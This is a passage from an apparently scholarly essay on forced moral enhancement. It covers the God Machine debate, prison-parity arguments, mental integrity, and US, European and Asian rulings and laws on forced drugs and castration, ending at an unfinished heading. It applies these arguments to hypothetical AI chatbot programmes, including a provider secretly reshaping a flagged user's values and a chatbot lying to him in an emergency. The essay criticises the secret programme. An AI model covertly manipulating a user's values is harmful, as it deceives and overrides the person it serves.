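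People who chose to connect to the machine might lose no autonomy. Savulescu and Persson compare them to Ulysses, who had his crew tie him to the mast so he could hear the Sirens without steering towards them. But few criminals would volunteer, so ending serious crime would mean connecting some people against their will. Savulescu and Persson accept this, and cite John Stuart Mill's principle that power may be used against people's will only to prevent harm to others.

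Mill's principle specifies which aim can justify using power over someone, but not which means are acceptable, so it doesn't settle the matter. In the same chapter of *On Liberty*, Mill put the "inward domain of consciousness" first among the things liberty should cover.

### Freedom to fall

The philosopher John Harris has been the most persistent critic of these ideas. He argues that being able to do right is worthless without the freedom to do wrong. In Milton's *Paradise Lost*, God likewise says that he made man "sufficient to have stood, though free to fall". In *Moral Enhancement and Freedom*, Harris (2010) prefers upbringing, education and general improvements in thinking, none of which targets moral emotions directly.

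Persson and Savulescu (2016) reply in *Moral Bioenhancement, Freedom and Reason* with a case based on the work of the philosopher Harry Frankfurt. Suppose a woman considers killing her business partner, thinks of his children and decides against it. Unknown to her, a mechanism in her brain would have forced this decision on her if she had been about to decide otherwise. The mechanism never had to act, and she decided for the same reasons as someone without it. She therefore seems to deserve the same credit, even though she could not have decided to kill him.

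Harris compares her to a man who is not free to leave the room he is sitting in because it is locked, though he doesn't know it. Persson and Savulescu answer that the man still stays freely. If he could have tried the door but didn't bother because he wanted to stay, it would be odd for his freedom in staying to depend on whether the door was locked.

This reply succeeds as a point about praise and responsibility. But Harris insists, in a passage quoted in *Moral Bio-Enhancement, Freedom, Value, And The Parity Principle*, that "The issue is not praiseworthiness; it is liberty". Harris (2016), in *Moral Blindness*, gives better examples of people losing liberty without noticing. In one, a government secretly cancels the passport of someone who happens never to travel. In another, a machine replaces a dying patient's hoard of painkillers with sugar pills, and the patient dies without taking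 any.

These examples show that an idle mechanism can take away freedom, but they don't show that the God Machine takes away much that matters. People have good reasons to want to travel, and some have good reasons to want control over their own deaths, but nobody has a claim to be able to commit murder. *Moral Bio-Enhancement* similarly criticizes Harris for not adequately explaining why the freedom to fall should outweigh the good of people behaving morally. But *The ethical desirability of moral bioenhancement*, a review of the debate, quotes Bronstein asking whether moral perfection is worth a large loss of autonomy.

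Harris also worries that people subject to the machine could never learn from their moral mistakes. Persson and Savulescu reply convincingly that they could still learn from petty theft and tax evasion, and that whatever a murderer learns is not worth a life. They cite Ivan Karamazov, who asks in Dostoevsky's novel why anyone should know good and evil if that knowledge requires the abuse of a small child.

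### Who would control the machine

Harris thinks living under the machine would be like selling yourself into slavery. Persson and Savulescu say it would be more like living under laws, which leave people free in most of what they do. They concede that the machine would restrict people more than laws do, because people can break laws.

Sparrow (2013), in *Better Living Through Chemistry?*, argues that a machine that can erase murderous intentions takes away people's freedom altogether, because whoever controls it could presumably erase other intentions too. He draws on the philosopher Philip Pettit's example of a slave whose kind master could thwart any of his plans but happens never to do so. Most people would say that the slave is still unfree, because he lives at someone else's mercy. Sparrow's conclusion seems too strong if the machine's limits are really secure, but his argument does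 mean that the limits matter as much as the interventions.

Likewise, a provider that can secretly change how its chatbot treats any one of a million users has power over all of them, including those whose treatment it never changes.

Harris asks how anyone would regulate, challenge or review the God Machine. In their 2016 reply, Persson and Savulescu suggest regular review by an elected assembly. The assembly could add an act to the prohibited list if people began to commit it often. Some acts, such as killing and torturing innocent people, would be permanently prohibited, and others permanently permitted. If members were about to vote to change any of these permanent rules, the machine would change their minds. Persson and Savulescu admit that this limits democracy, but point out that democracy is fallible, citing Hitler.

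The assembly is an improvement for borderline acts but helps much less with the permanent lists. Many constitutions also contain rules that an ordinary majority can't change, but a politician who disagrees with such a rule can say so, campaign against it and argue in court that judges have misread it. A politician whose mind the machine has altered will think she was persuaded. If the lists contain a mistake, the people responsible for correcting it would be unable to want to correct it.

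Review is also difficult because nobody notices the interventions. If the machine misclassifies a man's harmless plan as a murder plot and intervenes, he doesn't know he has anything to complain about, whereas someone wrongly imprisoned can appeal. The assembly would need complete records that the machine's operators could not edit.

The machine might also malfunction. Persson and Savulescu reply by comparing the machine with the Christian God, who allows people to torture children and so may be no more trustworthy. This comparison doesn't help anyone who has to decide whether to switch a machine on, because nobody had to make that decision about God. In his response to their paper, Harris adds that a machine able to think for itself might conclude that it should do something monstrous, such as making all future children blind to spare them temptation.

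Sparrow expects real programmes to go wrong for more ordinary reasons. An authoritarian government would probably find it easier to make people docile than to make them act for the right reasons, and could call the result moral improvement. He thinks it would be unwise to trust a government with such technology unless the country already had strong democratic institutions and educated citizens who respected one another's rights. He argues that such a country would probably not need the technology. This last claim is doubtful, since well-governed countries still have murders, but his warning about misuse doesn't depend on it.

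### Why a blocked decision is not a changed disposition

Savulescu and Persson themselves say that the God Machine is not a form of moral enhancement, because it doesn't improve anyone's motives. Suppose a man wants to kill his brother over an inheritance. The machine stops him, but he still resents his brother and wants the money, and he might form the same intention every week for years. The machine restrains him as a locked door would, except that it acts on his mind, and it leaves his disposition unchanged.

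It may be impossible to alter a decision without altering anything else. *Objections to the God machine thought experiment* questions whether the machine is intelligible, given how beliefs, desires and intentions are usually thought to be related. If the man still believes that his brother cheated him and still wants revenge, it is hard to see what would keep him from deciding on murder again a second later. The machine would have to either intervene constantly or also change the belief or the desire, which would be a much larger interference.

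*Moral Bio-Enhancement* illustrates the difference with Anthony Burgess's novel *A Clockwork Orange*. Doctors condition the violent Alex to feel so sick whenever he is about to attack someone that he can't go through with it. This treatment leaves his motives unchanged, and he can still choose violence. A revised treatment could change his motives by altering his emotions so that he would never choose violence.

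Arguments about the machine therefore don't directly apply to a programme like the one in the parole case. Harris's objection is weaker against such a programme because a calmer prisoner can still stab someone, just as a kind person can still be cruel. Savulescu and Persson describe John, an Oxford mathematician who walks past the same beggar every day. After taking a drug that makes him more sympathetic, he notices that the beggar is suffering and gives her an apple. They say he acts for reasons, as anyone might, and is no less free than before.

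In other ways, changing someone's disposition is harder to justify than what the machine does. The machine interferes for an instant, and only when somebody would otherwise become a victim. A man who has lost his wish to be feared has lost it at work, at home and with his daughter, even on the thousands of days when he wasn't going to hurt anyone.

Improving people's motives would also offer less safety than the machine. Harris points out that in 2008 Persson and Savulescu wanted safe and effective moral enhancement to be compulsory, because even a tiny number of people with weapons of mass destruction could cause a catastrophe. The machine would stop all of them, whereas better motives would only make such acts less likely. An argument that depends on stopping everyone therefore can't support programmes that only improve motives.

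Finally, the God Machine never makes a mistake, whereas the chatbot provider in the earlier example would try to change about 1,000 harmless users. Someone could approve of the machine and still object to the provider's programme.

### The argument from prison

A less fanciful argument starts from the comparison with prison that Holmen also draws. Douglas (2014), in *Criminal Rehabilitation Through Medical Intervention*, suggests that committing a crime might make a person morally liable to some forms of medical treatment, so that the state would not need consent. Barn (2016), in *Can Medical Interventions Serve as 'Criminal Rehabilitation'?*, describes this as an argument by parity with imprisonment. Spelled out, it runs roughly as follows:

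1. The state may imprison people who have committed serious crimes, whether or not they consent.
2. It may do this because their crimes have made them liable to interference that protects other people.
3. Some medical interventions would also protect other people, and would harm the offender no more than prison does.
4. No right protects offenders against these interventions without also protecting them against prison.
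5. The state may therefore sometimes impose such interventions without consent.

Most people accept the first premise, but the comparison with prison depends on the prison's conditions. Many prisoners suffer assaults, overcrowding and untreated mental illness, and almost any drug seems humane compared with that. Douglas therefore compares treatment with a decent prison, as do Birks and Buyx (2018) in *Punishing Intentions and Neurointerventions*.

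An argument from parity can also be used against prison. Someone who is certain that forced medication is wrong, and who finds no relevant difference between medication and prison, could conclude that states should imprison fewer people. Birks and Buyx give some support to that conclusion by reporting that keeping someone in a British prison costs more than £40,000 a year, and that about two thirds of people sentenced to less than a year reoffend within a year.

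### What a crime makes someone liable to

The second premise is plausible, but being liable to one loss doesn't make an offender liable to every loss that is no worse. A man who doesn't repay a loan may lose his car but not his vote, even if he would rather give up voting than driving.

A natural answer is that an offender is liable to whatever is necessary and proportionate to protect others. Dore-Horgan (2022), in *'If we don't have consent, we need to have beneficence'*, attributes a view of this kind to the philosopher Peter Vallentyne. Pugh and Douglas similarly suggest that culpably posing a serious risk to other people's lives may be enough to justify imposing even harmful preventive treatment.

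On this view, much depends on whether the change is necessary. If the prisoner in the parole case would become just as safe through a programme that he could refuse, the board has no reason to force anything on him. A treatment that doesn't work can't be necessary either. Sertraline made no difference to violent offending in the Australian trial, so a court that forced it on him would not make the public safer.

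This is also why the third premise is hard to satisfy at present. While the prisoner is locked up, he can't stab strangers in bars, whereas the average programme for offenders seems to prevent about one in eight cases of reoffending. Treatment could still do more good in the long run, because he will eventually be released and its effects might last. But a state that replaced his last eighteen months in prison with a compulsory programme would probably give up reliable protection for weak protection.

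It is also hard to tell whether prison or the programme would harm him less. If he says he would rather spend eighteen months in a cell than stop caring about being feared, that is good evidence that the programme would be worse for him. A board that overrules him can't easily defend its decision by claiming it chose the milder option.

Birks and Buyx add that philosophers tend to discuss treatments whose only effect is to make people less likely to offend. Real treatments have other effects too. Drugs that lower testosterone can increase body fat and breast tissue, and they weaken a man's sexual desire for his wife as well as for children. Birks and Buyx doubt that this will change soon, because drugs generally have unwanted effects and any brain tissue that doctors alter has more than one function. Whoever approves a treatment should therefore judge all of its effects, not only the intended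 one.

### A right to mental integrity

The fourth premise has attracted the most criticism. One right that might distinguish treatment from prison is the right to bodily integrity, a person's claim that others not interfere with their body. Douglas argues that this right doesn't persuasively distinguish the two. After Barn and the legal scholar Elizabeth Shaw criticised his argument, he defended it in *Nonconsensual Neurocorrectives and Bodily Integrity* (Douglas, 2016).

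The outcome of this dispute matters little for AI. An injection goes through the skin and a magnetic coil sends a field through the skull, but a chatbot never touches anyone. If a person has a moral right that an AI programme could violate, it must be a right concerning the mind. Birks and Buyx note that Douglas himself regards interference with the mind as the most promising objection to compulsory treatment.

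Birks and Buyx define the interest in mental integrity fairly narrowly. Someone harms this interest by intentionally creating or altering a person's desire without engaging the person's autonomous thought, and against what the person autonomously wants. Hypnosis and brainwashing harm it, but giving someone arguments or evidence doesn't. Shaw bases the objection on respect for persons, and Bublitz and Merkel base it on autonomy. Birks and Buyx don't choose between the two.

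One reply is that prison also changes people's minds and can make them depressed, suspicious or hard. Birks and Buyx answer that even if prison and compulsory treatment did equal harm, the harms could differ in intention. A judge who sends a man to prison may foresee that he will become depressed without intending it, whereas a doctor who injects him to change his desires intends that change. If intended harm is harder to justify than harm that is merely foreseen, there is an objection to compulsory treatment that doesn't apply to prison.

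This answer works only for people who accept that intentions matter in this way, and many consequentialists don't. It also has trouble with the desires that make someone dangerous. Birks and Buyx allow that it may not be objectionable to interfere with a desire whose satisfaction would be wrong, such as a desire to have sex with children. Suppose a doctor gives a man a drug to weaken that desire, and it also weakens his desire for adults. The doctor intends to weaken a desire that may have no protection, and the effect on the protected desire looks like a side effect, much like depression in prison.

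One could respond that the drug works by lowering sexual desire in general, so the doctor intends the general loss as a means. That seems right for drugs that lower testosterone, but less convincing for a treatment that affected other desires only as a side effect.

The parole programme is also an awkward case because a wish to be feared is not always bad, whereas a wish to stab people who insult you clearly is. A boxer can satisfy a wish to be feared without wronging anyone, and a prisoner may need other men to fear him in order to stay safe. If the board forced the programme on him, it would be intentionally altering a desire that he could sometimes satisfy innocently. The conversations would still engage his own thinking to the extent that he could argue back, so they would harm his mental integrity less than putting a drug in his food would.

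Even if this moral right exists, it need not always prevail. Vallentyne notes in *Neurointerventions* that Birks and Buyx claim only that compulsory treatment is wrong in one respect, which other considerations may override. If the choice were really between altering one bad desire and letting a man kill a child, few people would let the child die. Mental integrity therefore raises the amount of harm a treatment must prevent to be justified, but doesn't rule treatment out.

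### Whether the offender must also benefit

Dore-Horgan accepts that the state may sometimes treat dangerous offenders without valid consent, but only if the treatment can be expected to benefit them. She argues that without consent, offenders need some other protection from abuse, and that safeguards other than this requirement are too weak. She doesn't claim that offenders have a right to benefit.

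Judging whether a treatment is proportionate requires estimating how dangerous someone is, and clinicians and judges tend to overestimate this for people the public fears and despises. A rule requiring the least harmful effective treatment is easy to satisfy when the alternative is a brutal prison. Dore-Horgan imagines a drug that suppresses a man's violent impulses but leaves him apathetic. The drug might be better for him than prison, but she would still not allow the state to force it on him.

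She argues that forcing treatment on someone is already a harm, so even a rule that treatment must do no harm would require it to do enough good to make up for that. A drug that gave an impulsive man better control of his temper could pass this test even if he had no recognised disorder.

Dore-Horgan's rule may leave a man worse off if he stays in prison because he can't have the apathy drug. She accepts that the rule would exclude some effective treatments, but thinks preventing abuse justifies this. Her position is easier to accept if the man can still choose the drug himself, with proper advice and no pressure from the authorities.

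She acknowledges that the rule also needs a definition of benefit, and suggests starting from what medicine, health policy and education already count as good for people. This works well for self-control, which helps almost anyone pursue what they care about, but less well for value change. Officials who want the prisoner to be gentle will naturally think that becoming gentle is good for him, and he may agree afterwards because the programme has changed what he considers good. A safer version of the rule would count only benefits he could recognise by his current values, such as keeping his job or seeing his daughter.

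### People who have done nothing

The argument from prison doesn't apply to the warehouse worker in the flagged-user case. No court has convicted him, and as far as anyone knows he has committed no crime. Without wrongdoing there is no liability, so the second premise fails.

A defender of the provider might say that the user is liable because of what he is planning. This is plausible if he has really decided to attack the supervisor and has begun to prepare. He would be culpably posing a serious risk to another person's life, and he could lose some protection before stabbing anyone. But the provider doesn't know that he is planning anything. In the earlier illustration, fewer than 1 in 100 flagged users were dangerous. The others had only been angry, curious or lonely, and being flagged by software along with nine attackers doesn't make them liable.

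Defence of others might justify change without consent, because it doesn't require that the person being stopped has done wrong. Suppose a man, confused by a drug someone secretly put in his drink, runs at a child with a knife. He isn't to blame, but a bystander may knock him down. People usually accept this kind of defence when the threat is real and immediate, nothing gentler would stop it, and the harm done by the defence is not out of proportion to the harm it prevents.

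The provider's secret programme does badly on each of these conditions. The provider's employee judged an attack possible but not imminent. The provider could have tried gentler or more open measures, such as telling the man that his messages were worrying and offering to connect him with a counsellor. If the programme were as effective as the average programme for offenders, it would alter the motives of about 900 people, most of whom had never been a threat to anyone, for each attack it prevented.

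During an epidemic, officials may order hundreds of people to stay at home although most of them turn out to be healthy. Altering dispositions to prevent harm would similarly burden many harmless people to protect a few. But people in quarantine know about the order and can challenge it, and it ends after a few weeks with their dispositions unchanged. The warehouse worker has none of these protections. If anything, quarantine supports measures that are open and temporary.

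Dore-Horgan distinguishes emergencies from continuing threats. In an emergency, doctors and officials may act against a dangerous person without benefiting him. Under the rules she reviews, the patient should generally benefit too when they manage a continuing threat from someone with a mental illness or an infectious disease. Five weeks of nightly conversations are a way of managing a continuing threat. If the worker would have attacked the supervisor, the programme might benefit him by keeping him out of prison. If he is one of the harmless majority, it can't benefit him in that way, and he may end up with a less accurate understanding of his own life.

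Teachers also shape people's motives without asking permission, but Sparrow argues that a teacher must be ready to justify the lesson if a pupil objects, and may turn out to be wrong. The worker can't object to an aim he doesn't know about. An open conversation about revenge would be much closer to education, and the provider probably wouldn't need any special justification for it.

Defence of others justifies more in an emergency. Suppose the man writes that he is sitting in the staff car park with a knife and has just seen the supervisor's car arrive. The chatbot could plead with him, bring up his sister or even lie to keep him typing until the police came. It would be trying to stop one act, as the God Machine does, and would have much better evidence than a question about when the car park empties. Once the police reached him, the emergency would be over, and the provider could no longer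 use it to justify continuing to work on his values in secret.

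## What courts and legislatures require before treatment is forced

An American prison may give a prisoner antipsychotic drugs against his will only if he is seriously mentally ill and dangerous, and the drugs are in his medical interest. The test for medicating a defendant so that he can stand trial is stricter. Laws that impose libido-lowering drugs on sex offenders often require much less than either test.

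### The panel that medicated Walter Harper

The rule for prisoners comes from the U.S. Supreme Court's *Washington v. Harper* (1990). Walter Harper went to prison in Washington State for robbery in 1976 and agreed to take antipsychotic drugs there. The state paroled him in 1980 on condition that he accept psychiatric treatment, then sent him back after he assaulted two nurses. In November 1982 he was in a prison centre for mentally ill offenders and refused to keep taking the drugs.

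When a prisoner refused drugs that a psychiatrist had prescribed, the centre's written policy required a hearing before a panel of another psychiatrist, a psychologist and the centre's associate superintendent. None of them could be treating the prisoner at the time. The panel could approve the drugs if he had a mental disorder that left him gravely disabled or likely to do serious harm to himself, other people or property. The psychiatrist on the panel had to be in the majority.

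The prisoner got at least 24 hours' notice, with the diagnosis and the reasons for the drugs. He could attend the hearing, call witnesses and question staff. He could have help from an adviser who understood psychiatry, but not from a lawyer. He could appeal to the superintendent and then to a court. The panel reviewed the case after seven days, and his psychiatrist then had to report to the prison service's medical director every two weeks. A later version of the policy added a new hearing after 180 days.

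Washington's highest court thought this too weak. It wanted a judge to decide and the state to prove by "clear, cogent, and convincing" evidence that the drugs were necessary and effective. The U.S. Supreme Court reversed that decision six to three. The majority agreed that Harper had a significant interest in avoiding the drugs, which they thought caused uncontrollable and sometimes permanent muscle movements in 10% to 25% of patients. But they judged the policy by the lenient standard that American courts use for prison rules, which requires only that a rule be reasonably related to a legitimate aim of the prison.

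The requirement that treatment be in the prisoner's medical interest limits the ruling most. The majority accepted the policy because they read it as allowing the drugs "for no purpose other than treatment", and they relied on wide agreement among psychiatrists that the drugs work for illnesses likely to cause violence. They also confined the decision to antipsychotics. Under these limits, a prison could not use the ruling to justify sedating a violent prisoner who had no mental illness.

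### Why three judges distrusted the panel

Justice John Paul Stevens, writing for the three dissenters, pointed out that the policy did not mention the prisoner's medical interest. The panel only had to find that he was ill and either disabled or dangerous. The majority replied that a doctor had to prescribe the drugs first, and that medical ethics forbid prescribing them for reasons other than the patient's medical interest. Harper's records suggest that the majority trusted doctors too much. One of his psychiatrists, Dr Petrich, increased his medication to sedate him at night and spare others "the burden of supervising him as intensely".

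Stevens saw two conflicts of interest. Panel members judged colleagues who would later judge them, and as staff they had to consider keeping order as well as the patient. The rule barring treating psychiatrists from serving also applied only to the panel that approved the first seven days. On 23 November 1982, a panel without Petrich, who had recommended forcing the drugs on Harper, approved a week of treatment. Petrich then took the place of the panel's psychiatrist, and on 8 December the new panel approved long-term treatment without another hearing. He prescribed more drugs the same day.

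The majority answered that nobody had shown bias in Harper's case, and that outside reviewers might change little. An independent doctor at an Oregon hospital had agreed to forced medication in 95% of cases, while an internal panel in Minnesota had approved only 67%. The two hospitals had different patients, so these figures don't establish that insiders are stricter, but they suggest that an outsider is a weak safeguard if he nearly always agrees. Petrich's double role was inexcusable whatever the figures, because he was helping to review his own recommendation.

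Stevens also contrasted the policy with the centre's emergency rule, which allowed 72 hours of forced medication when serious harm was imminent. Under the ordinary policy, past behaviour was enough to justify treatment that could continue indefinitely. Harper's first period of forced medication lasted about a year.

### Medicating Charles Sell for trial

In *Sell v. United States* (2003), the U.S. Supreme Court considered whether the government could forcibly medicate a defendant just to put him on trial. Charles Sell, a dentist with a long history of delusions, was charged with insurance fraud and later with attempting to murder an FBI agent and a former employee who planned to testify against him. A judge found him unfit to stand trial, and he refused antipsychotic drugs. Two higher courts decided that he was not dangerous inside the institution, where his worst recent conduct was an infatuation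 with a nurse, so the government couldn't use dangerousness to justify medicating him.

The majority said yes, but only if a court finds all of the following:

1. Important government interests are at stake, such as trying someone for a serious crime.
2. The drugs are substantially likely to make the defendant fit for trial, and substantially unlikely to have side effects that interfere with his defence.
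3. Less intrusive treatments are unlikely to achieve substantially the same result.
4. The drugs are medically appropriate.

In Sell v. United States, the Supreme Court expected few cases to meet its test for forcibly medicating defendants to make them competent to stand trial. It sent Sell's case back to the lower courts, partly because the experts had mainly discussed whether he was dangerous and had left it unclear how side effects might affect his trial. He had also been confined for a long time, which made trying him less urgent.

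This test is harder to meet than Harper's because the government has to show that the drugs will probably work and that nothing milder would. Yet the majority advised courts to consider first whether they could authorise the drugs on another ground, such as danger, which they called a more objective question. That advice steers cases towards Harper's weaker test. Calling danger a more objective question also seems optimistic, given how often predictions of violence are wrong.

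PBS (2003) reported that the three dissenters in Sell v. United States thought the case had come to the Supreme Court too early. Defendants normally have to wait until after the trial to appeal. The majority allowed Sell to appeal sooner because he would already have been given the drugs by the end of the trial, and an acquittal could not undo that. This reasoning applies even more strongly to a programme that changes values, since someone whose values have changed may no longer want to appeal.

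### Two Californian patients who wanted treatment

Harper and Sell were trying to avoid treatment, but the two mentally ill women in *Aden v. Younger* (Court of Appeals of California, 1976) objected to rules that made treatment harder to get. One had received electroconvulsive therapy (ECT), which passes a current through the brain to cause a seizure, and might need it again. The other wanted psychosurgery. A new California law allowed these treatments only if the patient gave written consent after hearing all the risks, other treatments had failed, and three appointed doctors had reviewed the case.

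The judges held that the right to privacy includes privacy of the mind, so the state could restrict these treatments only for a compelling reason and by the least drastic means.

| Requirement | Psychosurgery | ECT |
|---|---|---|
| The patient hears all known risks before consenting | Acceptable | Acceptable |
| Doctors check that the patient is competent and willing | Acceptable | Acceptable |
| Doctors also decide whether a competent, willing patient should have the treatment | Acceptable | Unconstitutional |
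| The treatment must be "critically needed" | Too vague | Too vague |
| A relative must hear about the patient's condition | Breach of privacy | Breach of privacy |
| Notice and a hearing for the patient | Inadequate | Inadequate |

The judges in the third row treated psychosurgery and ECT differently because they regarded psychosurgery as experimental, irreversible and more dangerous. Citing the Michigan decision about John Doe, they also doubted that anyone could ever confirm that a detained patient had really agreed to it, so they accepted that a committee could decide for such patients. But removing the faulty parts would have meant rewriting the law, so they struck down both review schemes entirely, while keeping the patient's right to refuse psychosurgery.

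The judges noted that California was not trying to control what or how patients thought, but they still required a compelling reason for the rules because the rules might limit freedom of thought indirectly. By the same reasoning, programmes meant to change people's values would need at least as strong a justification. For example, a parole board that made a prisoner care less about being feared would be trying to change how he thinks.

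### Drugs and surgery as part of the sentence

Section 645 of California's Penal Code, passed in 1996, lets a judge order a testosterone-lowering drug for someone convicted of certain sexual offences against a child under 13, and requires the judge to order it after a second such conviction. Treatment starts a week before release on parole and continues until the corrections department shows the parole board that it is no longer necessary. An offender can avoid the drug by choosing surgical castration.

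The law requires no finding that the man has a mental disorder or that the drug suits him. For a second offence, the conviction takes the place of both findings. The test in *Harper* would at least have required a doctor to decide that this man needed this drug. The procedure for ending treatment is also odd, because the department that administers the drug has to make the case for stopping it.

Alabama made such drugs a condition of parole in 2019 for people convicted of sexual offences against children under 13. A parolee can stop taking them but then returns to prison. Louisiana went further in 2024 and let judges order surgical castration for serious sexual offences against children under 13. A medical expert must first determine that the offender is a suitable candidate. An offender who refuses the operation faces three to five more years in prison. Louisiana requires more medical evidence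 than California does, but it authorises a change that no later review can reverse.

Germany and Denmark have used chemical castration drugs only on volunteers, while Poland made them compulsory for some offenders, according to the BBC's *Chemical castration for sex offenders to be trialled in 20 prisons*. The Polish law, in force from 2010, covered men who had raped a child under 15 or a close relative. Shortly before a man's release, a court took expert advice and decided whether he needed treatment and what kind.

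In South Korea, the main issue was when that decision is made. The law lets a court order up to 15 years of drug treatment at a prosecutor's request if a psychiatrist has diagnosed a sexual disorder and the offender seems likely to reoffend. The court makes the order when it sentences him, but the injections begin shortly before his release, which may be ten or more years later. By then he may be ill, old or no longer dangerous. In December 2015 the Constitutional Court accepted compulsory treatment in principle but held that the law was defective because nobody had to check whether the offender still needed it. It gave legislators until the end of 2017 to correct this, and a prisoner can now apply for an exemption before release.

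A right to ask for reassessment doesn't help much if the treatment is permanent. In the Czech Republic, a sex offender could be surgically castrated only if he requested it and a commission of doctors and a lawyer approved. These formal requirements were stricter than any in California. But the commission had no power over the detention that put pressure on men to ask for castration. For that reason, the Council of Europe's anti-torture committee doubted their consent. In 2009 the committee called the practice degrading and asked the government to stop castrating detained men.

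### England's voluntary pilot and the pledge to explore compulsion

England offers the drugs only to prisoners who agree to take them. The service began at Whatton prison in 2007, and a pilot in the south-west later extended it. In May 2025 an independent sentencing review led by David Gauke, a former Lord Chancellor, recommended continuing the pilot. Shabana Mahmood, then the justice secretary, went further and told MPs she was "exploring whether mandating the approach is possible". *Medication in men who have committed sex offences*, an article in the *BMJ*, explained that the drugs might become mandatory in "some cases", but that nobody had defined which ones.

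In September 2025 her successor, David Lammy, announced that the pilot would expand from four prisons to twenty. The Ministry of Justice's *More sex offenders given chemical suppressants* says that about 6,400 offenders would be able to ask for the drugs along with psychological treatment, though the ministry expected only hundreds more to receive them. Lammy told MPs that the evidence was limited but positive, according to Newswav's *Chemical castration pilot of sex offenders to expand to two more regions*. Treatment under the expansion was voluntary, but he too said he would consider making it compulsory for some offenders, according to Scottish Legal News' *UK government to expand chemical castration trial for sex offenders to north of England*.

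Don Grubin, a forensic psychiatrist who has studied the service, told the BBC that forcing someone to take the drugs "would be very unethical" and that most doctors he knew would resist it. He described the service as doctors treating patients, with less reoffending as a side effect. Gauke's review likewise said that the drugs should never be used to manage risk, and stressed that English medical law depends on valid, informed consent.

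Ministers replied that public safety comes first, and Lammy said in the Ministry of Justice announcement that the government had a duty to use "every method available" to rehabilitate offenders and protect the public. That is a good argument for offering the drugs widely, but it doesn't show that doctors should force them on anyone, and it is even weaker for men whose offences were about power.

Governments also have a practical reason to wait, because they will struggle to show that compulsion is necessary while they can't supply everyone who wants the drugs. Winder, Grubin and colleagues found that only a limited number of prisons offered the service and that men leaving prison needed a smoother transition to treatment in the community. Grubin mentioned a middle course, making the drugs a condition of parole. Doctors would then be treating men who had agreed, although their consent would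 be under the same pressure as in the parole case.

By the summer of 2026 people were speculating that the government was backing away. Madsen (2026) reports in *Pædofile kastreres* that Lammy denied it, but the remarks quoted there are about offering treatment in more areas and keeping dangerous people under control, and do not promise compulsion. Lammy then left the post of Lord Chancellor, and the Ministry of Justice's *New measures to tackle prison drones, drugs and boost employment* (2026) names Alex Norris in that role on 28 September, so Lammy's denial is a poor guide to what the government will do next.

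Singapore's home affairs minister, K. Shanmugam, told parliament in September that the country might consider chemical castration drugs if evidence showed that they reduce crime (Lok, 2026, *What is chemical castration?*).

### Comparing the rules

| Rule | Who decides | What they must find | How long it lasts | Way out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Harper* | Panel of prison staff | Serious mental illness, danger and medical interest | No fixed limit, with regular reviews | Appeal to the superintendent, then a court |
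| *Sell* | Judge | The four conditions above | No fixed limit, but only to make a trial possible | Appeal before the drugs start |
| Psychosurgery rules in *Aden* | Patient and three doctors | Consent, competence and failure of other treatments | Permanent | Refuse or withdraw beforehand |
| California, 1996 | Judge, with no discretion after a second conviction | Listed offence against a child under 13 | Until the parole board accepts that it is unnecessary | The board's decision, or surgery |
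| Louisiana, 2024 | Judge | Conviction and medical suitability | Permanent | Refuse and face more years in prison |
| Poland, 2010 | Court, before release | Conviction and a need for treatment | No fixed limit | A court can end it |
| South Korea | Court, at sentencing | Sexual disorder and risk of reoffending | Up to 15 years | Apply for exemption before release |
| Czech Republic, in 2009 | Offender and an expert commission | The offender's request | Permanent | Don't ask, and perhaps stay detained |
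| English pilot | Prisoner and doctor | Consent and clinical need | While he agrees | Withdraw consent |

The rules don't become stricter as the treatment becomes harder to reverse. A Louisiana judge can order surgical castration on less evidence than a federal judge needs to order tablets for a defendant like Sell. Legislators treated castration as part of the punishment, while the judges in *Harper* and *Sell* were deciding when the state may impose medical treatment. Castration is still a medical intervention when it is part of a sentence, so the medical questions should apply in both cases.

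### Which tests an AI programme could meet

If the board in the parole case made its programme compulsory, the programme would fail the first condition of the *Harper* test, because the prisoner has no serious mental illness. Wanting to be feared is not a disorder, and a programme that removes this wish in order to protect strangers is hard to describe as in his medical interest. The board also couldn't point to the kind of professional agreement that supported antipsychotic drugs.

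The programme would also have trouble meeting the conditions in *Sell*. Preventing another stabbing is an important interest. But if the programme did as well as the average one for offenders, about seven in eight of the men who would have reoffended would still do so, so it would be far from "substantially likely" to work. The board would also have to explain why the voluntary version wasn't enough.

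A court might never apply these tests, though. Judges developed them for drugs and surgery, and parole boards already require people to attend courses and therapy. Harper's parole depended on psychiatric treatment. A lawyer for the board could say that a chatbot is just another course. That seems right for a programme that teaches men to walk away from a fight, but less convincing for one designed to change what they value. The state could then find it easier to impose a conversation meant to change a man's values than a drug meant to treat his symptoms, because the conversation doesn't touch his body.

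Some of the procedures would suit an AI programme. The board could give the prisoner notice, let an adviser help him, and keep complete transcripts, which are better evidence than the minutes of Harper's hearings. It could also reassess him every month at little cost, avoiding the delay that troubled the South Korean judges. But a chatbot that both treats him and scores his progress is in Dr Petrich's position, and so is a company that sells both the treatment and the assessment. Someone with no stake in the programme should do the scoring. The prisoner should also be able to question a person who can explain and defend the score, because a chatbot's explanation of its own score may not describe how it reached it.

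In the flagged-user case, the warehouse worker gets no notice, hearing or appeal. If a state agency treated him this way, it would fail even the lenient procedural test that the prison in *Harper* passed. But the constitutional limits in *Harper* and *Sell* apply to governments, so a private company acting on its own initiative would not have to meet them.

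## How programmes to change offenders and dissidents were abused

Several abusive programmes had formal approval. A British court made hormone treatment a condition of Alan Turing's probation, an Oklahoma jury ordered that Jack Skinner be sterilised, and psychiatric patients in Ontario signed consent forms before taking LSD in a locked room. An approver who required only legal authority or a signature could have allowed all three.

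### Paralysing prisoners in California

Succinylcholine, sold as Anectine, paralyses voluntary muscles, including those used for breathing. Doctors use it to relax patients' muscles during anaesthesia or electroshock therapy. In The Gay Liberation Book, an activist writes that staff at two Californian institutions forcibly injected people with it to frighten them, at least 90 at Atascadero and 67 at the prison system's medical facility in Vacaville. The activist cites a monograph by Atascadero's own doctors but wrongly calls Vacaville "the state prison for gays", so the figures may not be reliable.

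In 1967, James Mackey, a prisoner, agreed to go to Vacaville for electroshock therapy. He later sued, saying that staff had given him succinylcholine without his consent and that he still woke from nightmares unable to breathe. His lawyers said the staff were testing whether fear and pain, combined with psychological suggestion, could change how prisoners behaved. A district court dismissed the case as a complaint about medical malpractice.

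A federal appeals court revived Mackey's case. In *Mackey v. Procunier*, Merrill (1973) wrote for the majority that such experiments, if proved, could raise serious questions about cruel punishment or "impermissible tinkering with the mental processes". The third judge dissented, convinced by the record that Mackey had consented. The ruling only let the case continue, so it doesn't establish what happened to him. After Mackey had left, *This Date in UCSF History* (1971), an article from the student newspaper Synapse, reported that a new unit at Vacaville was about to use the drug.

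### The locked room at Oak Ridge

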